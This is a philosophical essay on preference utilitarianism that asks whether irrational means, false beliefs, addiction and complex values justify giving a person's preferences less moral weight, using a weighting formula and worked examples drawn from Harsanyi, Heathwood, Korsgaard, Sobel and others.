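# Irrational Means, Complex Values and the Moral Weight of Preferences

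## What it means to give weight to a preference

The moral weight of a preference is how much its satisfaction counts in favor of an act when other people decide what to do. Economists often judge how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, and in one family of moral theories, only preference satisfaction counts. But people choose poor means to their ends, hold false beliefs, contradict themselves, and want many things that are hard to describe or to satisfy. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is a reason for others to give such preferences less weight. The question is difficult partly because giving a preference less weight can mean several things, some of which have nothing to do with how much a person matters.

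### Preferences and their strength

A preference is an attitude that ranks one state of affairs above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to a particular agent and relates two things, so "Ann prefers tea to coffee" reports a preference, while "Ann wants tea" reports a desire. A desire for tea can still enter the same calculations if it is restated as a preference for having tea over not having it. People usually rank outcomes rather than objects. Whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter.

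Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, holds that preferences in economics are total, meaning that they rank options after the agent has taken everything into account. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes this and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference. Whether preferences are total matters when adding them up. A total preference for staying at home already includes the desire for quiet and the desire to save money, so a sum that includes all three counts those desires twice.

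A ranking of someone's preferences does not show how much more they want one thing than another. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied a way to measure this using gambles. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and we set tea at 1 and water at 0. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed cup of coffee and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, coffee is at 0.7. Because the zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, the method measures how strongly Ann wants coffee compared with the other things she wants, but not whether she wants it more than Bob does. Anyone who adds Ann's preferences to Bob's must also judge how their units compare.

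Most philosophers tie the strength of a desire to action. On this account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the stronger of two desires is the one the agent would act on if she believed she could satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. Rival accounts measure strength by the pleasure that satisfaction would bring, how good the thing seems, or how insistently it draws attention. These measures can give different results. A parent who is very sleepy is less disposed to act for a child's welfare, but presumably wants it no less. Burdman (2025) argues that desire strength has several dimensions and that none is intrinsically privileged. If that is right, a single number for strength is a simplification, and the choice of measure will sometimes determine whose preference prevails.

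People want some things for their own sake (intrinsic desires) and others only because they believe those things will bring about something else (instrumental desires). Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only for her ski trip. She has to cancel the trip, and it snows anyway. The snow seems to do her no good, so desire theorists usually count only intrinsic desires. This also keeps them from counting a benefit twice when she does get to ski, once for the skiing and again for the snow.

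Heathwood also describes a case that poses a problem for the restriction, in which a father wants to see As on his son's report card. When the As arrive, this seems good for the father, even though his desire may be merely instrumental. One possible reply is that the grades are an instance of the son's doing well, not a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such wants "realizer desires", and a theorist could count them as part of the intrinsic desire that they realize.

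### From one person's good to a sum over everyone

The preference-satisfaction theory of welfare is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that what they want comes about. Most of its defenders hold that satisfying a stronger desire brings a larger benefit, and on the standard version the person need not know that a desire has been satisfied. Defenders differ over how to assess a whole life. Some add up all the satisfactions and frustrations within it, while others ask which life the person most wants to lead. As Heathwood points out, these approaches can conflict, because a person may prefer a life with less preference satisfaction. The economist John Harsanyi gave the theory its best-known slogan, "preference autonomy", the principle that the ultimate test of what is good for a person can only be that person's own wants and preferences.

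Hedonists hold instead that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that objective list theorists include goods such as knowledge or friendship, which do not consist merely in pleasure or in getting what one wants.

Preference utilitarianism adds that the right act is the one that produces the most preference satisfaction, summed over everyone and weighted by strength. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, motivates this view by imagining a universe whose only inhabitant, Chris, cares about nothing except building domino towers. In that universe, it seems right to build the towers. Then Dorothy appears, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers and whose preference is twice as strong as Chris's. Tomasik concludes that her preference should get twice the consideration and that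 it is best to prevent the towers.

A single formula covers this sum and the various ways of adjusting it:

V(a) = Σᵢ mᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ × sᵢⱼ × pᵢⱼ(a)

Each preference contributes c × s × p to the value of an act, where s is the preference's strength, p is the probability that the act satisfies it, and c is a factor from 0 to 1 that fixes whether, and how far, the preference counts. The sum of these products for each agent is multiplied by m, the agent multiplier, which scales all of that agent's preferences according to what kind of agent it is. The value of the act is the total across all agents. Plain preference utilitarianism sets m at 1 for everyone, with c at 1 for intrinsic desires and 0 for merely instrumental ones.

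The formula has no separate term for frustrated preferences. If a frustrated preference counts as minus s, c × s × p becomes c × s × (2p − 1). This doesn't change the ranking of acts as long as every act leaves the same agents with the same desires, but the ranking can change when an act creates new desires. Tomasik mentions the odd possibility of giving everyone an additional preference that 2 + 2 = 4. Under the formula, this would be a gain, though many people would deny that anything had improved.

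### Where a discount can enter

A discounted preference gets less weight than an otherwise equal preference of the same strength. The example of Chris and Dorothy shows that a smaller number can be reached in many ways. If m and c are 1 for both, a world with towers scores 1 and a world without them scores 2.

Suppose someone sets Dorothy's multiplier at 0.4 because they consider her a lesser kind of agent. The world without towers now scores 0.8, so the towers should go up. The multiplier also applies to all her other preferences. If she later wants a glass of water, that wish counts at 40% too.

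Lowering c is more selective. If Dorothy minds the towers only because she expects the noise of falling dominoes to keep her awake, her opposition is instrumental and its c is 0, but her desire to sleep keeps its full weight. Some theorists go further and replace actual preferences with informed ones, which are the preferences a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. This changes which preferences are in the sum as well as their weights.

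A lower s may just correct an overestimate of how strong a preference is. If Dorothy complains loudly but minds the towers only at strength 0.8, giving her 0.8 is not strictly a discount, since anyone else would get the same for a preference of that strength. But s can also fall through normalization, which rescales each agent's preferences to a common measure before adding them up. This multiplies all of Dorothy's strengths by the same factor, so the arithmetic is the same as for a change in m. The justifications differ, because people normalize in order to treat agents alike, while an unequal multiplier needs a reason to treat them differently.

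Brain size also makes it harder to separate m from s. Tomasik compares a decision in the brain to an election, in which the weight of a preference depends on both the winner's margin and the size of the electorate. On this view, a creature with more neurons might have stronger preferences, so someone who has already counted brain size in s should not count it again in m.

A low p works differently from all of these. Suppose attempts to stop the towers succeed only 40% of the time. An attempt then has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 for Dorothy plus 0.6 × 1 for Chris, or 1.4, which is still better than letting Chris build. The attempt is worth making at any chance of success above zero, as long as trying has no downsides. Dorothy's preference still counts in full, but it is hard to satisfy. When there are other projects to work on, a low p may well be a reason to put effort into them instead,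 but this is a judgment about where effort does the most good.

Doubt about what Dorothy wants can have a larger effect. If the evidence gives a 40% chance that she opposes towers at strength 2 and a 60% chance that she does not care, the expected weight of her opposition is 0.8 and Chris may build. The multiplier of 0.4 gives the same result, but talking to Dorothy could resolve the doubt and restore the full 2, whereas it would not alter a verdict about what kind of agent she is. Inferring an agent's preferences is also a technical problem. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) uses Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, to extract utility functions from agents embedded in a simple simulated physics. The output of such a method can be uncertain without implying anything about how much the agent matters.

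### Welfare, claims and authority

The sum over preferences also leaves out distinctions that people rely on when they deal with one another. Take Ruth, a retired teacher who plans to spend her savings on a boat and sail it alone across an ocean. She gets seasick, dislikes solitude, and will miss a year with her grandchildren. She wants the voyage more than anything else at the moment, but over her life it will frustrate far more of her desires than it satisfies.

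The voyage is bad for Ruth, and a preference-satisfaction theorist who adds up desires over a lifetime can agree. She still has authority over the decision, meaning that her choice settles it. Her friends may argue with her, but they may not hide her passport. But she does not have much of a claim, meaning something she could demand because others owe it to her. Her neighbors do not have to pay for the boat, however badly she wants it. If she capsizes, though, most people would say that she has a strong claim to rescue, and that her poor judgment in setting out does not cancel it.

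Moral philosophers have often used one notion for all of these purposes. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, finds that measuring the urgency of people's claims solely by their preferences gives results strongly at odds with our intuitions. We seem to use objective standards instead, though he admits that the reasons for doing so look inconclusive and possibly circular. In a later Tanner Lecture, Scanlon describes the common supposition that a single idea of well-being guides a person's own choices, gives friends and parents something to promote, and determines how a person's interests count in moral argument. Ruth's case suggests that these roles need separate treatment. The epigraphs to the collection *Preferences* show how far apart the positions are. In one, John Rawls denies that wants, however intense, are "by themselves reasons in matters of justice". Another is the claim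 that any demand by any creature ought to be satisfied for its own sake.

A preference utilitarian can try to count claims and authority as part of the sum. Ruth's claim on her neighbors would then be the weight of her desire for a boat against their desire to keep their money. Her authority would rest on her desire to run her own life, with its own c and s, plus the bad effects of letting people overrule each other. Enough weight on the other side would override it, and Tomasik accepts that the view can oblige people to act against their own wishes. Others treat authority as a limit on what anyone may do to Ruth, whatever the total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself. One could hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalism, which is interfering with someone against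 their will for their own good. So proving that Ruth's desire deserves a low weight would not show that anyone may stop her.

### Four meanings of "complex values"

Talk of complex values can refer to at least four things. They affect different parts of the formula.

An agent may have many separate ends. Someone who wants friends, music, a just society and a win for the local football team contributes four terms to the inner sum, while Chris contributes one. Whether the total should grow with the number of terms is a question about counting, and it arises even if each end is simple.

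A single end may also need a long description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora wants a cup of tea, but she might well protest that she has not got what she wanted if the tea is stale, laced with arsenic, or brought by a robber. Each condition lengthens the description of what would satisfy her. She still has only one desire, and its strength need not change. But an act can fail to satisfy it in more ways, so p falls, and observers are more likely to be wrong about what she wants.

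We might also base c on desires about desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that the ability to form them makes us persons, and a case from Derek Parfit suggests why they might matter here. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always be able to get one. Adding up satisfied desires implies that you should accept, but Parfit expects that few people would. One remedy is to count only the desires that a person wants to have. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since the lives of animals and unreflective people are not all worthless. It is also doubtful that desires about desires have special importance as such. A man woken by a drunken reveler may want not to act on his desire to yell, purely because he does not want rocks thrown at his window. This higher-order desire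 is merely instrumental, so its c is 0 under the usual restriction.

Finally, "complex" may describe the mind that holds the values, with its memory, planning, self-reflection and emotion. This complexity might justify a larger m. Tomasik finds it plausible that animals have more moral weight than a thermostat because they are more complex. He would give the thermostat's "preference" for a set temperature extremely little weight, if any.

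An intricate mind need not have complex ends. Tomasik imagines conscious aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. Their minds might be far more intricate than ours, but their goal can be stated in one line. A mouse wants food, warmth, safety and the company of other mice. Anyone who gives humans a higher multiplier because they want a variety of things has to explain why the mouse, which wants more kinds of things than the aliens, should not get a higher multiplier than they do.

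## Wanting the wrong means to one's end

People often want something useless because they think it will bring them something they care about. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers medicine B because he believes it is. B is quite ineffective against his type of pneumonia.

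### Ron's two medicines

Suppose Ron's desire to recover has strength 10, m and c are both 1, and his chance of recovering is 0.9 with A and 0.1 with B. Giving him A is then worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, and giving him B is worth 1. His doctor has a strong reason to favor A, and that reason comes entirely from what Ron wants. Ron is wrong only about p, and his error doesn't affect the result because the formula uses the real chance of success (in practice, the doctor's best estimate of it).

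Harsanyi reaches the same verdict by saying that Ron's informed preference is for A, since he would prefer A if he knew the medical facts. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, discusses a similar case in which Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, unaware that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Regan points out that if Harsanyi means to ignore only desires like this one, his theory is less ambitious than it might seem, because it still requires us to satisfy people's ultimate preferences, even those that grew out of ignorance or bad logic.

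We shouldn't add Ron's wish for B to the sum, because it is just his desire to recover, counted a second time at the odds he mistakenly gives B. He thinks B gives him a 0.9 chance of something he wants at strength 10, so his desire for B would have strength 9. If we added this, giving him B would be worth 1 + 9 = 10, while giving him A would still be worth 9, which would imply that the doctor should give him the useless medicine.

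Double counting is easier to overlook when the patient wants the right medicine. Lena has the same illness, wants to recover just as much, and correctly asks for A. If we count both desires, treating her with A is worth 18, while treating someone who wants to recover just as much but has no opinion about medicines is worth 9. If only one course of A were left, Lena would get it because she had read about it. Any other means she wanted, such as a taxi to the pharmacy, would also add to her total.

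Ron may also hate it when his doctor overrules him. If he wants to get his own way at strength 3, B is worth 4. That desire belongs in the sum, although it doesn't change the result. Comparing 9 with 4 doesn't settle whether the doctor may give him A against his will, because that is a question about his authority.

### Counting only intrinsic desires

The usual restriction to intrinsic desires prevents double counting. Heathwood's skier gains nothing from the snow once her trip is cancelled, and Ron likewise gains nothing from getting B, the medicine he asked for, if he stays ill. If a nurse mixes up the bottles and he recovers on A, he has what he cared about.

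Many desires are only partly instrumental. Harsanyi describes someone who prefers one concert to another both for the music and because she may meet friends there. Suppose her desire to go has strength 6, with 4 for the music and 2 for the company. Then c for going to the concert is 4/6. The other 2 belongs to her desire to see her friends, which going will satisfy only if they turn up.

Heathwood's father, who wants to see As on his son's report card, is a harder case. One way to test whether he wants them only as a means is to imagine that the school awarded them by mistake and the son has learned nothing. If the father would still want the As after learning this, he wants them at least partly for their own sake and they count. If he wouldn't, his desire for them is probably a realizer desire, which his desire for his son to do well already covers. The case is a problem for the restriction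 only if he wants the As purely for what they will lead to, such as a university place, and they benefit him even though nothing comes of them. But then he is in the same position as the skier, and he seems to have gained only the pleasure of opening the envelope, which he presumably wants for its own sake.

It can also be unclear whether a desire is instrumental or intrinsic, because one kind can turn into the other. Harsanyi calls this "transmutation". An engineering student who studies mathematics only for his computations may become fascinated by it. As this happens, his desire to do mathematics starts to count in its own right. Harsanyi warns that the same process can lead people to devote their lives to making money or keeping fit, at the expense of things they would care about more if they were better informed. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* stays neutral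 on whether to exclude instrumental desires, partly because its author finds them difficult to tell apart from intrinsic ones.

There may be no instrumental desires to exclude. This possibility goes back to Murphy (1999), *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, and Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, reports an argument for it that he got from Murphy. Desires explain actions, and Ron's desire to recover, together with his belief that B will cure him, already explains why he asks for B. We therefore do not need to suppose that he also desires B.

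Pruss adds an argument that resembles the objection to double counting. Suppose a perfectly rational person wants something at strength 10 and is certain that a particular means is necessary and sufficient for it. She will be motivated to pursue the means at a strength of at least 10. A separate desire for the means would push her motivation above 10, but it is irrational to pursue a means more strongly than one wants the end. Pruss concludes that instrumental desires either don't exist or are just a desire for the end combined with a belief about how to get it.

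Heath White, replying in the comments, doubts that desires add up in this way and objects to treating them as "mental hydraulic forces". He also compares desires to beliefs. If I believe one thing because it follows from two others, my belief in the conclusion seems to be something more than my belief in the premises. Similarly, Ron could have a real desire for B that rests on his desire to recover.

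This dispute makes no difference to how much weight Ron's preferences should get. *theorizing about desire* (2008) considers someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. Intuitively, he wants to eat it, but we can explain his behavior just as well by saying that he wants a tasty snack and has a false belief about the apple. Either way, it would not be good for him to satisfy a desire to eat the plastic apple. Similarly, if Ron desires B, the c of that desire is 0, and if he doesn't, there is no desire for B to weigh.

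The restriction does not deal with every false belief. Another of Heathwood's characters craves a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Intrinsic desires like his need a different treatment.

### Knowing the means and not taking them

Suppose instead that Ron knows A works, but doesn't take it even though the bottle is next to his bed. An observer might conclude that he does not much want to get better. Suppose also that A's only drawback is a foul taste, which he wants to avoid at strength 1, and that taking it raises his chance of recovery by 0.8. If his desire to recover has strength s and he always acts on the stronger desire, he would leave the bottle alone only if 0.8 × s were less than 1, so s must be below 1.25. On this reading, giving his desire to recover a low weight does not discount it, because its strength was never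 10.

Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, explains what goes wrong if we always make this inference. She distinguishes mistakes from true practical irrationality. Someone who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar that she believes is vodka is mistaken about the facts, but her action makes sense given what she believes. To be truly irrational, she would have to violate a principle of practical reason by her own lights. If anyone who fails to take the means to an end either does not really want the end or is mistaken about how to achieve it, then nobody can violate the principle that we should take the means to our ends. Telling someone that she ought to see a dentist would amount to predicting that she would go if she understood what was at stake.

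Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, thinks the principle is a real requirement and grounds it in the agent's own autonomy. On her view, as Wallace (2001) explains it in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, to choose an end is to commit oneself to pursuing it, by accepting a general principle about what one has reason to do. This commits one to taking the necessary means. If Ron has made recovery his end, he breaks his own commitment by leaving the bottle alone, but only while recovery is still his end.

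Wallace objects that this leaves no room for weakness of will, or akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment. Suppose a teacher goes to the beach when he should be teaching a class. He may not believe that the pleasure of the beach is any reason to skip the class, so it is unclear what principle he has accepted. Korsgaard suggests that people in his position make an exception for the moment. But if this means he has decided that giving in is permissible, he is no longer acting against his judgment. If it means he is knowingly violating a principle he accepts, Wallace asks what is left of the claim that choosing involves accepting a principle. Wallace also mentions procrastination, where many people are extraordinarily good at pursuing an end they think is bad.

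Wallace agrees that choosing an end puts rational pressure on people to take the means, even if they do not fully endorse the end. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, he explains this pressure through coherence among the beliefs that go with an intention. For example, Ron seems incoherent if he intends to recover while believing both that only A will cure him and that he will never take A.

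On either account, Ron can leave the bottle alone and still want very much to recover. But this does not show that his desire is a 10. Korsgaard and Wallace discuss ends people have chosen, and people want many things they never set out to get. Ron's inaction is some evidence that his desire is weak, and we have to weigh it against whatever else we know about him.

It also matters what we mean by a strong desire. Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much thought that the pleasure isn't worth the risk to his health, but who can seldom resist the urge to smoke. His desire to smoke is more effective than his desire to quit, and it may feel more intense, but he would rather satisfy the desire to quit. If s measured effectiveness, Jack's friends would have a reason to bring him cigarettes. Harsanyi goes by which desire Jack would rather satisfy, and he takes Jack's seeking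 medical help as evidence that this preference is genuine. If Jack had turned down free treatment and shown no regret, we might reasonably doubt that he wanted to quit very much. Inaction is weaker evidence of not wanting something when a craving, for example, explains it.

### Addiction and compulsion

According to Harsanyi, the only way to find out a drug user's true interests is to find out his own well-considered judgment. If an addict reflects carefully on the relevant facts and decides that he would be better off without the drug, quitting is his informed preference, even if he seldom has the willpower to act on it. If he decides after the same reflection that he would be better off continuing, we have to accept that too. Harsanyi applies this to terminally ill patients who depend on painkillers. Most of them will presumably want to go on taking the drugs, but Freud refused any strong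 painkiller in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not being able to think clearly.

The addict's craving still matters. He may enjoy the drug intensely and dread withdrawal, and he should weigh both when he decides whether to quit. But once he has weighed them, adding the craving as a separate preference for the drug would count it twice. A helper who wants to give him what he prefers on the whole should help him quit and try to make withdrawal less unpleasant.

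Harsanyi is stricter about compulsions. Some people with obsessive-compulsive neurosis wash their hands very often for no obvious reason. Harsanyi admits that their behavior may be partly voluntary, but he thinks that at a deeper level it results from a more or less irresistible compulsion and goes very much against their true preferences. He calls their preference for washing "spurious" and says we should not regard it as a real preference. He says the same about people who deceive themselves into thinking they have fashionable tastes.

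Harsanyi concedes that it can be hard to tell a spurious preference from an unusual one. He suggests that the more incomprehensible and pointless behavior seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance, and he applies this to a man imagined by John Rawls who spends all his time counting blades of grass. But whether behavior seems pointless depends partly on who is looking at it, and an observer with little imagination could dismiss a great many preferences this way. Korsgaard has a related objection to saying that an addict doesn't "really want" heroin, since in one familiar sense he very obviously does. She suspects that "really" relies on an unstated view about what it is rational to want, and that view needs its own defense.

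There are better reasons for giving no weight to the washing. If the hand-washer washes only because he feels dread when he doesn't, his desire to wash is instrumental and its c is 0, like Ron's desire for B. His desire to be free of dread counts in full. Dragging him away from the sink would be a poor way to satisfy it, while effective treatment would be a good one. If he has no such purpose, a second reason may apply. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and he may be disposed to wash without finding it at all appealing. Neither reason depends on his behavior being too strange to reflect a real preference, and neither would exclude the grass-counter if he loves counting grass. The second would not exclude most addicts either, at least while they still find the drug appealing.

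### Present and future selves

Tomasik has another way to deal with self-destructive choices. He considers someone who has unprotected sex with a stranger at a high risk of contracting HIV. Utilitarians count future preferences as well as present ones, so they weigh this person's present desire against his future selves' desire not to live with AIDS. Suppose his desire for the encounter has strength 5, his risk of infection is 2%, and his desire not to have the disease will have strength 10 in each of the next 40 years. The expected frustration of his future desires is 0.02 × 10 × 40 = 8, which is more than 5. He should therefore not go ahead, even when his present desire is counted in full.

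This result depends on treating each year's desire as a separate item. If we count his wish to be healthy only once, the expected loss is 0.2 and the encounter looks like a good idea. Tomasik's reply therefore needs an account of how to add up desires over time. The reply also fits some cases better than others. Jack already wants to quit when he lights up, so the objection to his smoking doesn't have to come from his future selves. For people who crave a drug without liking it, Tomasik relies instead on their wish not to have the craving, which he thinks may override the craving or at least compete strongly with it. Parfit's drug case raises the same issue.

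Harsanyi measures how well off someone is only by that person's present informed preferences, so he would not count the future selves separately. The two approaches usually give the same result, since most people care about what happens to them later. But suppose a young smoker knows all the relevant facts and still cares very little about his old age. On Harsanyi's view, the smoker's present judgment determines how much his old age counts toward how well off he is now. On Tomasik's view, the old man's desire for healthy lungs counts as much as any other desire of the same strength, even though his younger self cared very little about it.

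### Lower weight and lower yield

People who choose bad means may also benefit less from help. Suppose Ron and Lena both need the last course of A. Each wants to recover with a strength of 10 and has a 0.1 chance of recovering without the medicine. Lena will finish the course, which gives her a 0.9 chance. Ron tends to stop taking his pills after a few days, which lowers his chance to 0.5. Giving A to Lena produces a gain of 10 × 0.8 = 8, compared with 10 × 0.4 = 4 for Ron. If nothing else is at stake, a preference utilitarian will give it to Lena.

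Someone who halved Ron's agent multiplier because he was irrational would also give Lena the medicine, but for a different reason. If a nurse offered to visit Ron every day and make sure he took his pills, his chance with A would rise to 0.9, the gain would be 8 for either patient, and the doctor would have no reason to favor either. With the multiplier halved, Ron's gain would be only 4, and Lena would still get the medicine however reliable the nurse was.

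A bad choice of means can even make someone a better candidate for help. If Ron is about to take B when there is plenty of A, a short conversation about his mistake raises his chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 8. Telling Lena the same thing achieves nothing, because she already knows it.

Harsanyi says that he has no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, although he has no right to forcibly stop him from drinking. He would refuse because he thinks the drink is against the alcoholic's own interests. This judgment is only about the drink and doesn't discount the alcoholic's other desires. It would give Harsanyi no reason to refuse if the alcoholic asked for a ride to a clinic.

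A doctor can easily penalize the same failure twice. Knowing that Ron rarely finishes his pills, the doctor might lower his estimated chance of recovery to 0.5, then decide that he doesn't want to recover very much and lower s to 5 as well. The gain from treating him would drop from 4 to 2. But if Ron stops because the pills make him sick, the second reduction is unjustified. His desire to recover is as strong as Lena's, and the lower chance of recovery already accounts for the pills he won't take.

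## Desires that rest on false beliefs

Heathwood describes a character, whom we can call Paul, who doesn't know he is allergic to cherries. Unlike Ron, Paul wants the pie for its own sake. The c of his desire is 1, so it counts in full, but giving him a slice would not benefit him.

Most philosophers who discuss such cases use idealization, which replaces Paul's actual desires with the ones he would have if he knew the facts. Heathwood prefers to leave Paul's desires for the pie and everything else as they are, and look at what else he would lose by eating it. Paul should go without the pie on either view, but only idealization can take away the weight of his craving.

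### What people would want if they knew more

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. On Mill's test, the better of two options for someone is the one she prefers, moral considerations aside, when she is fully acquainted with both. Sobel's examples show that ignorance can distort desires in either direction. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire for pineapple, though he would love it if he tasted it. Going by actual desires seems to give too much weight to the wedding and none to the pineapple.

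In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered identifying a person's good with what he would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. This improves only the person's foresight. John Rawls applied a similar idea to whole lives, identifying a person's good with the plan of life he would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. The plan can change a great deal, but Rawls holds the person's more fundamental desires fixed and asks which plan would best realize them.

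Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires only knowledge of "established facts", while Sidgwick appeals to perfect information. If medicine had not yet discovered cherry allergies, Paul's craving would survive Brandt's test, even though the pie would make him just as ill.

Harsanyi describes informed preferences as a person's actual preferences without the distortions caused by his factual errors, which suggests that whatever does not depend on an error stays the same. He also admits that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, unlike actual preferences, which show up in what people choose and say.

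Peter Railton instead imagines a version of Paul who has full and vivid information and makes no errors of reasoning, and asks what this advisor would want the actual Paul to want. The advisor knows more than the actual Paul, but his advice is for Paul as he is, with his existing ignorance, tastes and circumstances.

### Caviar and contempt

James Griffin's example of caviar shows why this difference matters. Griffin agreed that he would change much of what he wants if he fully appreciated all the possibilities. But he has not had that education, and without it he might not benefit from the things it would teach him to want. Giving him caviar now would not benefit him unless it was part of training his palate. Suppose a fully informed Griffin would want caviar at strength 5. If we put his informed desires into the sum and give him a spoonful now, the formula registers a gain of 5 even though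 he dislikes it.

Heathwood suspects that the underlying problem is a lost connection between a person's good and what that person finds attractive. This connection was one of the main reasons for adopting a desire theory. Railton's advisor restores some of it. The advisor knows that the actual Griffin dislikes fish eggs, so he will probably not want Griffin to have any.

Neither person currently wants what we are offering, but pineapple seems to be a better gift than caviar because the person who gets it will like it at the first bite. We can explain this without idealization if we count the desires people come to have. Someone halfway through his first slice of pineapple wants to be eating it, and that desire is satisfied. But this explanation treats a new, satisfied desire as a gain, so it also seems to recommend giving everyone a preference that 2 + 2 = 4. A defender would have to explain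 why the pineapple is different. Perhaps it is different because the person enjoys it.

Heathwood points out that the advisor might find his actual self's ignorance and poor taste pathetic, and wish him ill. Griffin's advisor might want him shot for being so uncultivated, or want him given caviar anyway. We could require the advisor to be benevolent, like the one Richard Arneson describes, whose sole aim is the well-being of the person he advises. But this looks circular, because something would then count as good for Griffin if someone who wants what is good for him would want him to get it.

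A less circular repair would ask what the advisor would choose if he were about to forget everything he had learned and go back to living Griffin's life. This question does not mention well-being, and an advisor who chose out of contempt would have to live with the result. The problem would be rarer, but it would remain if the advisor were reckless about his own future or thought he deserved to suffer.

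### Whether one mind could take in every life

Full information is harder to imagine when the choice is between whole lives. A woman who grew up in a closed religious community may never have wondered about living anywhere else, and not knowing the alternatives is part of what her life is like. If her advisor knows what it is like to be a jazz pianist in Chicago, he can't experience her life as she does, and if he forgets the pianist's life in order to do so, he can no longer compare the two.

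He might live each life without any memory of the others and then get all the memories back at once. But her contentment may look different to someone who also remembers the clubs in Chicago. The result may also depend on the temperament of whoever makes the comparison.

Doubts of this kind became prominent in the mid-1990s, and *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) quotes several. Sobel called the hope of assessing welfare from a fully informed vantage point misguided, though he later defended the rationale for idealizing. Connie Rosati argued that an actual person might not recognize the fully informed person's judgments as authoritative. Don Loeb thought the two would be so different that it is hard to see how one's motivations could be relevant to the other's good. The economist Tyler Cowen went further and said that a self with radically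 different mental capacities "is a different individual altogether".

These objections are much weaker against idealizing Paul. He needs to learn one fact about cherries, and he can do that without finding out what it is like to live in Chicago. The objections matter most when someone is choosing a career or a religion, because what she would need to know might turn her into a different sort of person.

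### Why a subjectivist should idealize

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more basic objection, which Sobel sets out at length. Subjectivists about welfare think that things are good for us because we desire them. Enoch asks why, in that case, it should matter whether our desires are well informed. He compares idealization to changing a watch's battery, which we do because we want the watch to show the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and a new battery would achieve nothing. Similarly, improving the conditions under which someone forms desires seems to make sense only if there is already a fact about what is good for her that her desires can get right.

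Enoch considers the reply that idealized desires give more plausible verdicts about cases. He grants this for the sake of argument, but many theories could produce the same verdicts, so he wants an independent reason to prefer the subjectivist's. A subjectivist could also reply that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that his argument does not count against subjectivists who openly set out to revise ordinary thinking about value. Sobel notes that many prominent defenders of idealization do that, so the objection applies to fewer subjectivists.

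Sobel also doubts that anyone adopted full information just to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that we could know very little about what a fully informed agent would want, so it would be a strange device for rigging a theory. He thinks the real rationale is simply that we should go by desires people form with an accurate understanding of what an option would be like.

His analogy is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters might clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil one flavor. They can run the test double-blind so that nobody steers it towards a favored result. These steps give her a better idea of what each flavor is like, without assuming that one is best for her regardless of which she prefers.

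This seems to be a good answer to Enoch when the question is what something is like. But Paul already knows what cherry pie tastes like, and his mistake is about what happens in the hours after he eats it. The rationale covers his case only if we treat the option as the pie together with its aftermath. An informed Paul would prefer to avoid that combination, though he may crave the pie as much as before. He would prefer to go without because he has learned that eating it would frustrate other desires he already had.

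### Good in itself and bad overall

Heathwood's answer relies on those other desires directly. Suppose Paul wants the pie at strength 6, wants not to feel sick at strength 10, and wants to go for a hike tomorrow at strength 4. If the pie is certain to make him ill, eating it satisfies a desire of strength 6, while going without it satisfies desires with a combined strength of 14. All three desires count in full, and the total still favors keeping him away from the pie.

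In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) compares two possible lives of a thirsty man beside a polluted river, one in which he drinks and one in which he doesn't. Over his whole life, the man does better if he doesn't drink, because he avoids the frustrations of being ill. But in the first few minutes, before the pollution has any effect, he is better off if he drinks, because he has had the drink he wanted and his throat is no longer parched. Satisfying the desire is therefore good in itself and bad only because of what follows.

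The same reasoning applies to a man who knows he needs dental work but doesn't want to face the drill. He has all the relevant information. Avoiding the drill is good in itself for him, but the resulting toothache and difficulty eating make it bad overall.

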